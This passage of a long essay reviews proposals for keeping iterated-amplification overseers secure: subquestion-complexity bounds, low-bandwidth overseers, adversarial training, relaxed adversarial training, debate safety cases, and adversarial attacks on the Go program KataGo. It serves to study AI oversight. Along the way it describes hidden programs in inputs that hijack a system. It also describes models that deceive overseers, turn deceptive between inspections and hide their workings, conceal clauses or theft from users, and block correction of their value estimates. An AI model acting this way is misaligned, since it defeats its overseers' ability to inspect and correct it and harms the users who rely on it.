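Now suppose that every question splits into N subquestions, and that a subquestion Q′ can arise from several parent questions Q1, Q2 and so on. The process reaches Q′ through a given parent Qi if it chooses the subquestion strategy (probability 1/2), draws Qi (probability µ(Qi)) and then picks Q′ from the N subquestions (probability 1/N). Adding up the parents, and allowing for other ways to reach Q′, gives

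µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qi) / 2N

So a subquestion is simpler than its parents if it has enough parents. For example, "When did X happen?" could be a subquestion of "Did X help cause the Great Depression?", "Was X a consequence of the Spanish flu?", and many other questions. The table shows the bound for N = 16 when every parent has a complexity of 40 bits.

| Number of parents | Σµ(Qi) | Lower bound on µ(Q′) | Complexity of the subquestion |
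|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2⁻³⁷ | 2⁻⁴² | below 42 bits, so it may not have fallen |
| 32 | 2⁻³⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | below 40 bits, perhaps only just |
| 64 | 2⁻³⁴ | 2⁻³⁹ | below 39 bits |
| 1,024 | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ | below 35 bits |

When the parent questions are equally likely, 2N of them (here 32) are enough, so a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from. "Does this clause let the landlord raise the rent?" easily does this if the clause is standard. A subquestion that repeats the tenant's name, the address and the rent could have come from only one lease, so the bound doesn't show that it is any simpler.

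If every split removes at least one bit, every round adds at least one bit to the simplest attack. Each added bit doubles the number of random draws needed to find the attack, so twenty rounds would make the search at least a million times longer. Security amplification is supposed to achieve this multiplication.

Christiano wrote of his measure that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use", though he expected that a better one existed. He thought it would require a way of splitting in which any small set of subquestions connects to a much larger set of possible parents. Otherwise, an attacker might find a small family of strange questions that mostly lead to one another, and splitting would never make them simpler.

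Another weakness is that µ describes someone who draws questions at random, whereas attackers search for failures. The spheres experiment showed how much random draws can miss. An attacker who can calculate which changes bring a model closer to failure might find a 60-bit attack with little more effort than a 40-bit one. Meta-execution would probably make such calculations harder, because the attacker would have to work through a long chain of randomly worded messages, but the complexity argument doesn't measure that effect.

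### The low-bandwidth overseer

The argument works only if simple questions are safe, and Christiano thought people could test whether they are. One person thinking up a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a small team could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where between the two attacks would start to appear.

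These figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, so the 39-bit subquestion in the example above is already in the uncertain range. It would need many more splits before it was clearly safe.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders named two versions of the overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever seems useful. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a limited set, whether they come from the original question or from other copies' replies, and handles everything else through pointers. Saunders estimated how much a copy could see at each end of Christiano's range.

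| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possible inputs | About 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Restricting the inputs to a list has a large advantage over random testing, because people can check every item and leave an attacker no unchecked input to choose. If each person checks 200,000 questions a year, checking 10⁸ would take 500 person-years, which is a lot of work but possible, while checking 10³⁰ would be impossible. However, the limit has to cover everything a copy remembers. If a copy can receive two messages in succession, each from a list of 10,000, there are 10⁸ combinations to check.

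Saunders also pointed out that a table listing a response to each input could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, a person who can receive only a limited number of possible inputs. Anyone who doubts that such a table could do a task, however many times the system consults it, should also doubt that the overseer could. Christiano accepts this and hopes that a fairly small set of responses is "universal", meaning that enough uses of it can produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use basic reasoning steps that people explicitly understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messier set learned from people.

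Saunders argued that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people must first work out how to reason in explicit tiny steps, which the AI then learns. This differs from the large team of sensible humans that people often imagine when they find iterated amplification plausible. Realising this made him more nervous about the approach.

A commenter on his post suggested a compromise where a high-bandwidth overseer designs the low-bandwidth one. Another reader worried that if an input had corrupted the high-bandwidth overseer, its design might contain the same harmful input and corrupt the people who inspected it. One answer was that an overseer made of 10²⁰ calls might be likely to fail, but one made of 10¹⁵ calls might not be, and might still be enough to produce a good design. This would help against corruption by chance, but less against an attacker who can put a harmful input into the original question.

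### Programs hidden in the input

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois argued in the discussion that limiting what each copy sees might protect the copies without protecting the system. Meta-execution is Turing complete, which means it can run any computer program given enough time and memory. An attacker could therefore hide a program in the input and get the copies to run it.

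A lease could manipulate the system's output through definitions and cross-references. Clause 4 might define a term by referring to clause 9, which replaces it with something else if clause 12 applies, and so on for a hundred steps. Each copy of the model correctly looks up one definition and makes one substitution. The system ends up reporting whatever the landlord arranged, even though no copy has read a phrase that triggers a flaw in it or accepted a bad argument.

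Langlois recognised that a system able to run any program needn't run the ones that strangers give it. But he thought it would be difficult to stop a system from doing so, because computer systems very easily acquire the ability by accident. In return-oriented programming, a well-known type of attack, the attacker can't alter a program's code but can control the order in which fragments of it run, which is often enough to make the program do anything. Langlois suspected that any system useful for answering general questions would have the same weakness.

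Christiano awarded this argument $3,000 and described it as a reason to think security amplification is harder than people might expect. He had partly answered it in earlier writing, where he considered that harmful patterns might spread through a group whose members all behave well. He thought that applying security amplification to the whole group could probably deal with these patterns, but said the tools for analysing such cases were missing.

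The objection is serious because an attacker could exploit something the scheme requires. Christiano needs a small set of simple responses that can produce any kind of reasoning when the system uses it often enough, and such a set can also carry out an attacker's instructions. Checking all 10⁸ inputs doesn't help, since every response may be correct. A firm habit of treating the input as something to describe, never as instructions to follow, would help, but the two would be hard to separate because reading a lease properly involves following its cross-references. This kind of flaw comes from the amplification step rather than from H, who might well notice the trick when reading the whole lease.

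### Pieces too small to show the attack

Saunders added that the developers might have to accept that some inputs can take over the system, and hope that these are hard to find. In that case, a copy that sees very little is also less able to recognise such an input and stop it, so the added security of each copy may be offset by reduced security of the whole system.

Suppose one clause of the lease lets the landlord change the house rules at any time, and another allows eviction without notice for any breach of the rules. A person who read both would object at once, but a copy that sees only one has less reason to. The system could compare the clauses in pairs, but a lease with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs, and if the problem involves three clauses, there are 1.3 million combinations.

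Saunders himself replies, in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, that the copies have little time and information when they answer a question, but can be prepared beforehand without such limits. AI safety researchers could spend years training the people who act as overseers, write a manual on how requests can go wrong when split into small pieces, and test the overseers with difficult questions before using them. This should catch the kinds of trap that the researchers foresee. The system has to detect other kinds by itself, and small pieces make that harder.

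One participant proposed an experiment that could settle some of this. A malicious expert would recommend deceptive actions in a simulated environment, to test whether a system of copies with little context could detect them all. The natural organisation to run it was Ought, a research nonprofit that was testing whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces. Saunders said Ought had no plans to do so, though he thought the experiment would be interesting.

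### Skills that do not survive splitting

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and one of the closest critics of Christiano's plans, raised the problem of translation. A good translator has learned the skill from years of examples and can't explain most of it. The translator can use this knowledge only when seeing a whole sentence in context. If each copy of the translator sees only one word, most of the skill is lost.

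Christiano agreed that it would be lost. After enough rounds, he wrote, the system might know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He thought this was acceptable as long as the system learned to use outside sources safely, including human translators.

Dai extended the problem to the qualities that are supposed to make the system safe. Christiano wants the overseer to be corrigible, which roughly means trying to help its user and keep the user in control. Dai argued that people's understanding of how to do this may be as hard to put into words as their skill in translation. An overseer working in small pieces would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities without realising it. Learning the missing knowledge from people outside the system leads back to the original dilemma, because an attack in a large piece may corrupt them, but they can't use what they know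 if they see only small pieces.

Christiano replied that corrigibility requires less than Dai supposed. If a user asks for money and the system hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object, he regards that as incompetence. The system is incorrigible if it hides the theft because it knows that the user would stop it. A system working in small pieces has to avoid only deliberate wrongs like hiding the theft from the start, and it can get better at understanding people over later rounds. Dai agreed that the post had misunderstood how Christiano used the word "corrigibility", but Christiano called the post a reasonable, though not decisive, objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

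Christiano also described how splitting might preserve some skill at translation. Given a sentence, a copy considers every way of dividing it in two, asks other copies for the plausible meanings of each half, and asks which combinations make sense. Dai tested this on a sentence chosen for its subtle ambiguity, about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time. Christiano's sketch reached one reading fairly directly, but he thought the other would need a much deeper search, perhaps through a large database of similar sentences.

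Machine-learning systems learned to translate by training on pairs of translated sentences, without learning any explicit linguistics. A system that splits sentences would need the linguistics as an intermediate step, and that could be harder to learn than translation itself. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification. Dai also asked how the system would correct a bad translation. A programmer checks whether each part's output makes sense, but in this system no part has enough information to judge this. Saunders suggested tracing the error back through the subquestions, and Christiano preferred to add the failure to a store of experience that the system consults in future decisions. Neither had worked out the details.

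Dai compared people who work on such small pieces to transistors, and reasonably asked why developers shouldn't just write the program instead. Christiano answered that a person can do more with even a small input than hand-written code can. He added that people might be able to write a program that is correct but too slow to use, which amplification and distillation could then speed up.

These replies make the loss of skill seem tolerable, but developers who want safety still have to use small pieces and accept a system that is weaker, at least at first, than one built by a competitor who uses larger pieces. Dai objected that the method seemed able to offer either safety or the best performance but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to compete only with particular AI techniques, not with everything a system could learn from people.

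### Harmless questions that add up to harm

The complexity argument also assumes that a group behaves well if its members do. Christiano himself gave a counterexample. Suppose the overseer, deciding what to do for a user, asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless. But the description is bound to be slightly wrong, and the answer to the second question is whatever behaviour scores highest on it. That behaviour may include stopping the user from correcting the description.

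His remedy is for the overseer to ask instead what to do given that this is its best guess about the user's values, so that checking with the user remains an option. Even a trivial request needs some of this care. A copy asking for the fastest way to make toast should also ask about the advantages and drawbacks of that way.

The difference is easy to miss. Dai and Saunders had both studied Christiano's work closely, yet both misunderstood the example when they first read it, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too. If specialists find the distinction confusing, the plan can't rely on an overseer's good sense to draw it. Christiano said much the same, and he expected this part of the plan to go well only because he expected progress in understanding which kinds of optimisation cause the trouble. Security amplification doesn't provide that understanding, and until somebody does,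 splitting a question to remove one flaw may introduce another.

### What became of the idea

Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that he still thought the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why, but the most likely reason is the loss of skills. In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, he told one participant that their earlier comment had ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and forced him to lower his overall goals. He added that the point was so simple that he felt he should have seen it in advance. The translation example fits this description well. It shows that some human abilities disappear when no copy sees the whole input, and meta-execution alone can't recover them. Christiano believed that the scheme survived in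 a slightly different form.

Little work on meta-execution seems to have followed. Some years later, a commenter searched the forum LessWrong, found only one passing reference to meta-execution or security amplification from the previous three years, and asked whether researchers had given up on the problem. The only person who replied compared the approach to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and said the bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

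Christiano developed the question of whether simple steps are enough for any kind of reasoning in *Towards formalizing universality*, where he tried to define what it would mean for a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation. An overseer with this property would have any information the computation has, including any plan to deceive the overseer. He came to believe that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether its idealised end point, a person who can consult unlimited copies of the same arrangement, has this property. This moves the emphasis from keeping dangerous inputs away from the overseer to making sure that the overseer understands what it is overseeing.

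The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now takes a different approach to rare failures. Its researchers look for ways to estimate a neural network's average output from the network's structure, using less computation than running it on many random inputs. If the output is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise, the average is the failure rate, so a good enough method could detect failures too rare to turn up in testing. ARC has worked on simple multilayer networks and hopes other researchers will extend the methods to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Even a very low failure rate on random inputs would not show that a model is secure.

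## The argument that the overseer can find and repair flaws in the next model

Splitting inputs into small pieces does not remove the flaws that training adds to each new model. Christiano's second remedy is to expect such flaws and have the overseer search for inputs that make A1 misbehave before anyone relies on it. Developers then retrain A1 on what the search finds. In the bookkeeping model, this mainly reduces b.

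The overseer has a large advantage in this search because it can spend thousands of calls examining an answer that A1 produced in one. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, H inspects some of the new model's reasoning, and copies of the previous model inspect most of the rest. Thorough inspections take a lot of work, so the overseer does them rarely and at random, and penalizes the model severely if it fails one.

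### Two guarantees

Christiano wants every model in the series to perform well on average on the tasks it will face, and never to behave harmfully on any input, however rare. As with corrigibility, honest mistakes don't count as harmful behavior. But if A1 hides a clause so that the tenant will keep relying on A1, Christiano calls the failure malign, because the model is using its intelligence against its user. He said that aiming to prevent only malign failures was important to his optimism.

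It also leaves out some adversarial vulnerabilities. If a landlord words a sentence so that A1 overlooks a ruinous clause, A1's failure may be an ordinary mistake, because only the landlord intends harm. An overseer could correctly certify that A1 has no malign failures even though this attack still works.

The two guarantees are supposed to pass from one model to the next by induction. Suppose A0 has both. If amplification preserves them, the overseer built from A0 also has both. Ordinary training then gives A1 the first guarantee, good average performance, because A1 learns from a competent overseer. Ordinary training can't give A1 the second guarantee in the same way, so the overseer has to search A1 for harmful behaviour and train it away. If the search succeeds, A1 has both guarantees and can help oversee A2.

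### Whether a good average is enough for the inspector

Wei Dai objected that neither guarantee ensures the overseer can find another model's flaws. An overseer with good average performance can still miss some obscure kinds of harmful behaviour. The other guarantee ensures only that the overseer won't behave harmfully itself, not that it will notice when another model does. Dai imagined an overseer that could find the flaws of every model it might have to inspect, except the one it had actually trained. Its average performance would be excellent, but the induction would still fail. Dai thought the argument needed a third guarantee, that each overseer can detect violations in all the later models of the series.

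Christiano answered that the average depends on which tasks it includes. About half of the overseer's training tasks would be attempts to verify that the current model is harmless, repeated as that model changes. An overseer that always failed on the current model would therefore fail on about half of its tasks and have a poor average.

Christiano added that the inspector does not have to be perfect. If it fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests fail, which is very different from A1 causing a catastrophe on 10% of inputs. If each search has a 90% chance of finding a flaw that exists, five independent searches would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. He hoped to use this to turn a guarantee about averages into one about the worst case.

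Dai objected that the bound on total error Christiano relied on might still allow the overseer to get the next 1,000 answers wrong. Christiano agreed, and said developers would then have to run the check 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. Dai also worried that a few harmful models could go undetected among the many that training produces. Christiano proposed stopping training once a model seems acceptable and testing that fixed version for much longer.

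This works well when the overseer misses flaws at random or hasn't yet learned to find them, but less well when it can't recognise a flaw. Christiano's scheme scores the copies' work by having the overseer evaluate a random sample of it. If the overseer wrongly approves A1's answer about the lease, the inspection counts as a success, and repeating it won't lower the score. Christiano's argument assumes that a learnable model could do most of the inspection well. He accepted that somebody has to show this, and wrote that "we are just screwed anyway" if no overseer can do it.

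### Three ways to search for rare failures

Ordinary testing can't establish that failures are very rare. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in n tests, developers then use it m times, and they had no prior view of its failure rate (formally, a uniform prior). The chance of at least one failure in use is

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, the risk of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. These figures assume that the inputs in use resemble the tests, but an attacker will deliberately choose inputs that don't.

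Christiano discussed three better methods. The first is adversarial training, with either a person or another model as the attacker. However, there may always be another failure to find. If it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure, a year of searching finds 24, and a search a thousand times as long finds only ten more. The model will encounter far more situations than any search can cover.

The second method is to inspect the model's internals. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Tests of behaviour might suggest that the humans always do as they are told. By looking inside their heads, the aliens might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Christiano thought such an inspection feasible because a malign failure requires intelligence, and gradient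 descent makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something during training. The machinery behind the failure should therefore be active on ordinary training data, where inspectors can study it without guessing what would trigger the failure.

That reasoning applies less well to the "squiggles" that Yudkowsky predicted. The misplaced boundary in the spheres experiment required no intelligence, and the network's performance on ordinary points gave no sign of it. Inspection also becomes less reliable if developers train against it. After many rounds of removing every failure they understand, they may be left with failures they don't understand. Christiano thought that a developer who was at all unsure of the methods should treat finding one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

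The third method, verification, aims to prove mathematically that no input makes the model misbehave. The proof needs a precise definition of misbehaviour, which nobody can write down, so Christiano suggested using the overseer's verdict as the definition. With a trusted model of H, developers could construct a trusted model of the first overseer, prove that A1 meets that overseer's standard, and use A1 to construct the next overseer. The guarantee would then extend to each later model in the series, provided that developers could establish it at the first step.

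Another researcher objected that verification would probably use the definition orders of magnitude more often than training does, and here each use requires running the overseer. Christiano replied that the extra computation might be modest if the required property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard. A proof of this kind also can't remove an inherited flaw, because if the overseer wrongly approves of an answer, that answer counts as correct in the proof.

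### Describing an input without producing it

A model could have a flaw that no adversary can trigger during training. Suppose it behaves well unless the input contains the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but the adversary can't find them. If someone published the factors years later, the model would start to misbehave. A simpler trigger would be any date after training ended.

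Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who developed one of Christiano's ideas under his guidance, analysed such cases in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary only has to describe an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of this number", rather than produce it. Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. Christiano had required that it still be easy for a good model to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a bad one if any exists. "An input that contains X" is therefore allowed, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could pass that test.

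Hubinger writes M for the model and Amp(M) for the overseer built from it. Amp(M) proposes a pseudo-input α, estimates how likely it is to arise in use, and estimates how likely M is to misbehave if it does. Training then reduces the penalty

P(α arises in use) × P(M misbehaves, given α)

For example, if one lease in 1,000 cites an invented court ruling and M would misbehave on a fifth of those, the penalty is one in 5,000. The factors might have only a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, and then the penalty would be only one in a billion even if M were certain to misbehave when they appeared.

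Weighting by probability makes sense for accidents, but it is risky against attackers. An input that would almost never arise by chance becomes common once somebody learns that it works, so Amp(M) would have to predict what attackers will discover. The penalty can also be too low when there are many flaws. If a thousand separate triggers each have a one-in-a-million chance of arising, the total risk is about one in a thousand, but the penalty for any one of them is one in a million. Amp(M) could choose a description that covers all of them, but it would then have to estimate the risk from less information.

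Hubinger thought the hardest requirement was that the overseer must be able to verify that a good model is good. The overseer starts out uncertain about every model and approves only those it understands well enough to rule out bad behaviour, so opaque models fail. If developers can't train capable models that are also transparent, none will be approved, and Hubinger concluded that the approach would then have little chance of working.

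The overseer can either check the model occasionally or make the check part of training, and Hubinger compared the two in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). With occasional checks, the model could become deceptive between inspections and obscure its workings before the next one. It might then fool even a stronger overseer, because deception may be easier to hide than to find. Training on the check pushes the model away from deception throughout training, but the model may learn to pass the check without having the property the check was meant to test. Hubinger regarded this as an overfitting problem that researchers could probably solve.

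### Inspecting a run of models

Hubinger also proposed using an older overseer to examine several later versions of the model at once. Let M_i, M_(i+1) and so on be successive versions during training, and let r be the smallest number of steps after which oversight starts to fail. At step i + r − 1, the overseer Amp(M_i) inspects the versions from M_(i+1) to M_(i+r−1). If it finds unacceptable behaviour, developers return to the version just before the fault appeared and retrain in a way that avoids it.

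The overseer can find where a fault began without inspecting every version. If r is 33, there are 32 versions. The overseer inspects the last one and, if it is faulty, repeatedly halves the range in which the fault could have begun. Five more inspections find the first faulty version, as long as the fault persisted after it appeared.

The proposal depends on change being gradual. A critic pointed out that training can use much more computation than the model does, and might eventually find every attack on the overseer. Hubinger answered that training would find them slowly enough for an earlier overseer to notice. The critic wasn't convinced. People sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight to the end, the critic said, and a future training method might do the same. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if it did. For the start of the series, when the model and its overseer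 are both weak, his argument relied more on people with good tools for understanding simple networks.

A more basic problem is that inspecting a run of models can remove only flaws that appeared during the run. If M_i had already inherited H's deference to court rulings, no later version introduced the flaw, and developers have no clean version to return to.

### Shared blind spots

Hubinger argues that many attacks on the overseer would fail because Amp(M) can consult M as often as needed and so should have all the information M has. This is fairly convincing for secrets, since a model that is triggered by the factors of a number must contain some record of that number, and an overseer with good tools might find it.

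A blind spot is different because the model contains no knowledge of the flaw for the overseer to find. When A1 processes the landlord's sentence and flags nothing unusual, nothing in A1 marks that output as wrong. An overseer with access to all the information in A1 will see that A1 classifies the lease as ordinary, and may well agree. Hubinger partly recognised this when he wrote that the questions that matter for oversight are mostly about M's internal structure, so the overseer needs more information about M than M itself has.

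The threat of random audits has the same limitation, because it can discourage a model from deceiving its overseer but not from making a mistake that neither of them knows about. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts that an overseer with unreliable evaluations can't be trusted to keep the next model safe.

The overseer may still catch a mistake without knowing its cause. If A1 judges a lease in one pass and the overseer goes through it clause by clause, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. This comparison works best for new flaws, which come from training A1 and may not affect the slower procedure. When the flaw is inherited from A0, the two answers are likely to agree. An overseer made of copies of A0 lacks the flaws that arose in training A1 but may also lack some of A1's knowledge, while one made of copies of A1 has both the flaws and the knowledge.

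An overseer that would recognise a mistake still has to find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) discusses a similar problem in debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human decides who is right. One system may build an argument so complicated that neither can locate an error in it with a realistic amount of computation, even though both know it contains one. An overseer could likewise know that A1 probably has a flaw but be unable to locate it.

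### An early attempt to train away failures

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports a 2022 attempt, proposed by Christiano, to find and repair a model's failures in practice. The model was a filter with 304 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that judged whether one sentence added to a three-sentence story excerpt described an injury.

After training the first filter on about 166,000 examples, Ziegler and colleagues ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept those that the filter still missed. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the filter's estimate of how likely an injury was. The three rounds added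 roughly 1,500, 12,500 and 4,900 training examples, respectively.

| Measure | First filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find an attack by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find an attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The random test showed no difference between the filters, though one took twice as long to attack, half an hour rather than a quarter of an hour. This is a small gain. Even if every further three rounds doubled the time again, which is optimistic, it would take about 46 rounds in total before an attacker with the tool needed a year.

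The researchers also tried each set of attacks on the other filters. The final filter resisted most attacks designed for the earlier ones, so the repairs had some effect beyond the exact examples in training. Attacks designed for the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining flaws were mostly old ones that nobody had repaired, and adversarial training had not introduced many new ones. This is encouraging about b, but it is weak evidence about inheritance because no filter learned from the one before it. The filters shared a pretrained network and most of their training data, which could explain why they failed on the same inputs.

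The team later said its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one member produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the final filter put the chance of injury at 0.10%. The filter had also learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples, most of which described injuries. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from recognising signs of the contractors' methods. It thought that retraining more often, and asking for flagrant injuries instead of borderline ones, would have worked better.

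The overseers in this experiment were people who could easily recognise an injury, so the main difficulty was finding the failures. Iterated amplification would have the same difficulty and would also need an overseer able to judge much harder cases. A reader's test with GPT-3 is slightly encouraging about whether an overseer could do that. GPT-3 missed the exploding eyes when asked directly whether the passage contained violence, but identified them when told to go through the text step by step. The slower procedure corrected the same model's fast answer, as the overseer is supposed to do. However, the test used only one passage, which somebody had already found. The team replied that an attack made for one model will often fail on another, and that the relevant test would be to attack GPT-3 itself with the same tool.

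### Tolerating a few errors and tolerating none

The more damage a single failure can do, the better the inspection must be. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to show before using an AI agent for research inside a company. In their scenario, the agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper before the developers reset the data centre. The developers use debate to train the agent to be honest and to keep correcting it during use.

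The argument has four steps. First, training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. Second, playing well means giving correct answers, except in a small fraction of cases. Third, continued training keeps the error rate below some level ε. Fourth, an error rate of ε isn't enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. The fourth step holds only in what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where the greatest loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before retraining, is small compared with everything at risk.

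Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance of serious sabotage is about 63% if it takes only one bad action, but less than one in a million if it takes ten. An attack can invalidate the second figure, because a single input that triggers a shared flaw can produce all ten bad actions together. Buhl and colleagues allow for coordinated errors by assuming that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, and by isolating each run from the others. Their agent also gets its questions from the developers, so an outside attacker has little chance to choose its inputs.

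In a high-stakes setting, the fourth step fails by definition, and the third fails because developers can't wait for a disaster and then retrain. Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument, though they weren't confident in either. The agent could generate many possible actions and have them checked before taking one, or researchers could find the situations in which a model behaves differently and include them in training.

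In his answer to Dai, Christiano places the inspection itself in the low-stakes setting, where an overseer that misses a flaw can still find it later. The decision to release the model remains high-stakes. If every inspection before release misses the same flaw, the model is released with it, even though any single miss could have been corrected.

Evidence that AI systems can check one another was limited when Buhl and colleagues wrote. In the experiments they review, debate helped judges reach correct answers when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this benefit had not carried over to settings where judges and debaters knew about equally much. An overseer inspecting a model built from the same copies is probably closer to the latter case, although the overseer has more time to think. Buhl and colleagues also lacked a reliable way to tell whether a model was avoiding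 some strategies in training so that training wouldn't reinforce them. They did not think their argument could yet make a strong case that a system was safe.

They expected good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. Random errors by the judges should cancel out during training, but systematic ones won't. If every judge defers to invented court rulings, debate will reward the system that cites them.

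## What Go programs show about search and inherited flaws

Programs that play the board game Go learn by a loop much like iterated amplification. Search makes a neural network play better, and the network then learns to reproduce what the search found. Researchers have attacked these programs to see how well they resist. If repeating the loop removed flaws in general, the strongest programs should have few left for an attacker to find.

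### A working version of the loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 points, and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when the attacks began, trains in a similar way.

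For any position, KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before playing, the program explores continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly walks down a tree of moves until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, then adds that position and evaluates it with the network. Each walk is called a visit. Whenever it is the program's own turn in the tree, the walk follows the move with the highest value of

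V + α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimate over the positions already explored after that move, p is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high average estimate so far, and the second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

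The searching program corresponds to the amplified overseer, because it calls one network hundreds or thousands of times to choose a single move. KataGo's distillation step trains the network to reproduce the search's choices and predict each game's winner. The improved network then guides the next searches. Later in training, a full search took 1,500 visits. The version researchers attacked had been trained on about 57 million games.

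Go programs are an imperfect comparison for iterated amplification. As Yudkowsky pointed out about AlphaGo, part of the training signal comes from the rules of the game and not from anyone's judgement. There is no human overseer, so there are no human weaknesses to inherit, but there is also nobody to notice an obvious blunder. The search also gives the network a whole board on every call, so a pattern of stones that confuses the network may be present in nearly every call. Go therefore tests whether more thinking by the same model removes flaws, but not Christiano's proposal to show each copy only a small piece of the input.

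### A flaw that a little search removes

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Each adversary began as a small random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It faced early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

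The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although it was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It takes one corner and scatters a few stones elsewhere. KataGo's network estimates that KataGo is far ahead, so KataGo passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, an area containing stray enemy stones doesn't count as territory, so KataGo loses. In a sample of 250 games, the network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won 1.2% of them.

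A small amount of search protects KataGo from this attack. When the adversary modelled KataGo's search accurately, it won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits and 8% at 16. From 32 visits on, it could no longer exploit KataGo. This is probably because two passes end the game, so a search that looks two moves ahead gets the true result from the rules instead of relying on the network's estimate.

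Amplification by search made KataGo's overseer nearly immune to the trick, since its training searches used far more than 32 visits, but the network distilled from it still had the flaw. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the adversary's games were very unlike anything in KataGo's self-play. If so, the network never got to learn the search's correct answers to such positions. In iterated amplification, too, an overseer that would answer correctly gives the next model no protection on inputs that never come up in training. Developers could keep using the slow overseer instead of the fast model, as Go players do when they run KataGo with search, but every call would then require the overseer's full computation.

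Further training reduced some simple weaknesses. An earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board. The later version lost at most 45% of such games, but it was also a larger network, so the extra training may not account for all of the improvement. Four visits of search were enough to make either version hard to beat this way.

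### A flaw that search leaves in place

Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. Training the new adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it found a different weakness. It sets up a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates a chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

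This strategy, called the cyclic attack, doesn't involve playing Go well. The adversary loses to amateurs, and on a public server it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games. Someone who has played for a few months might see the danger in time and can usually avoid it by first capturing the small group inside the ring.

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The adversary won 82% at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million, where a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. These last two win rates come from 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

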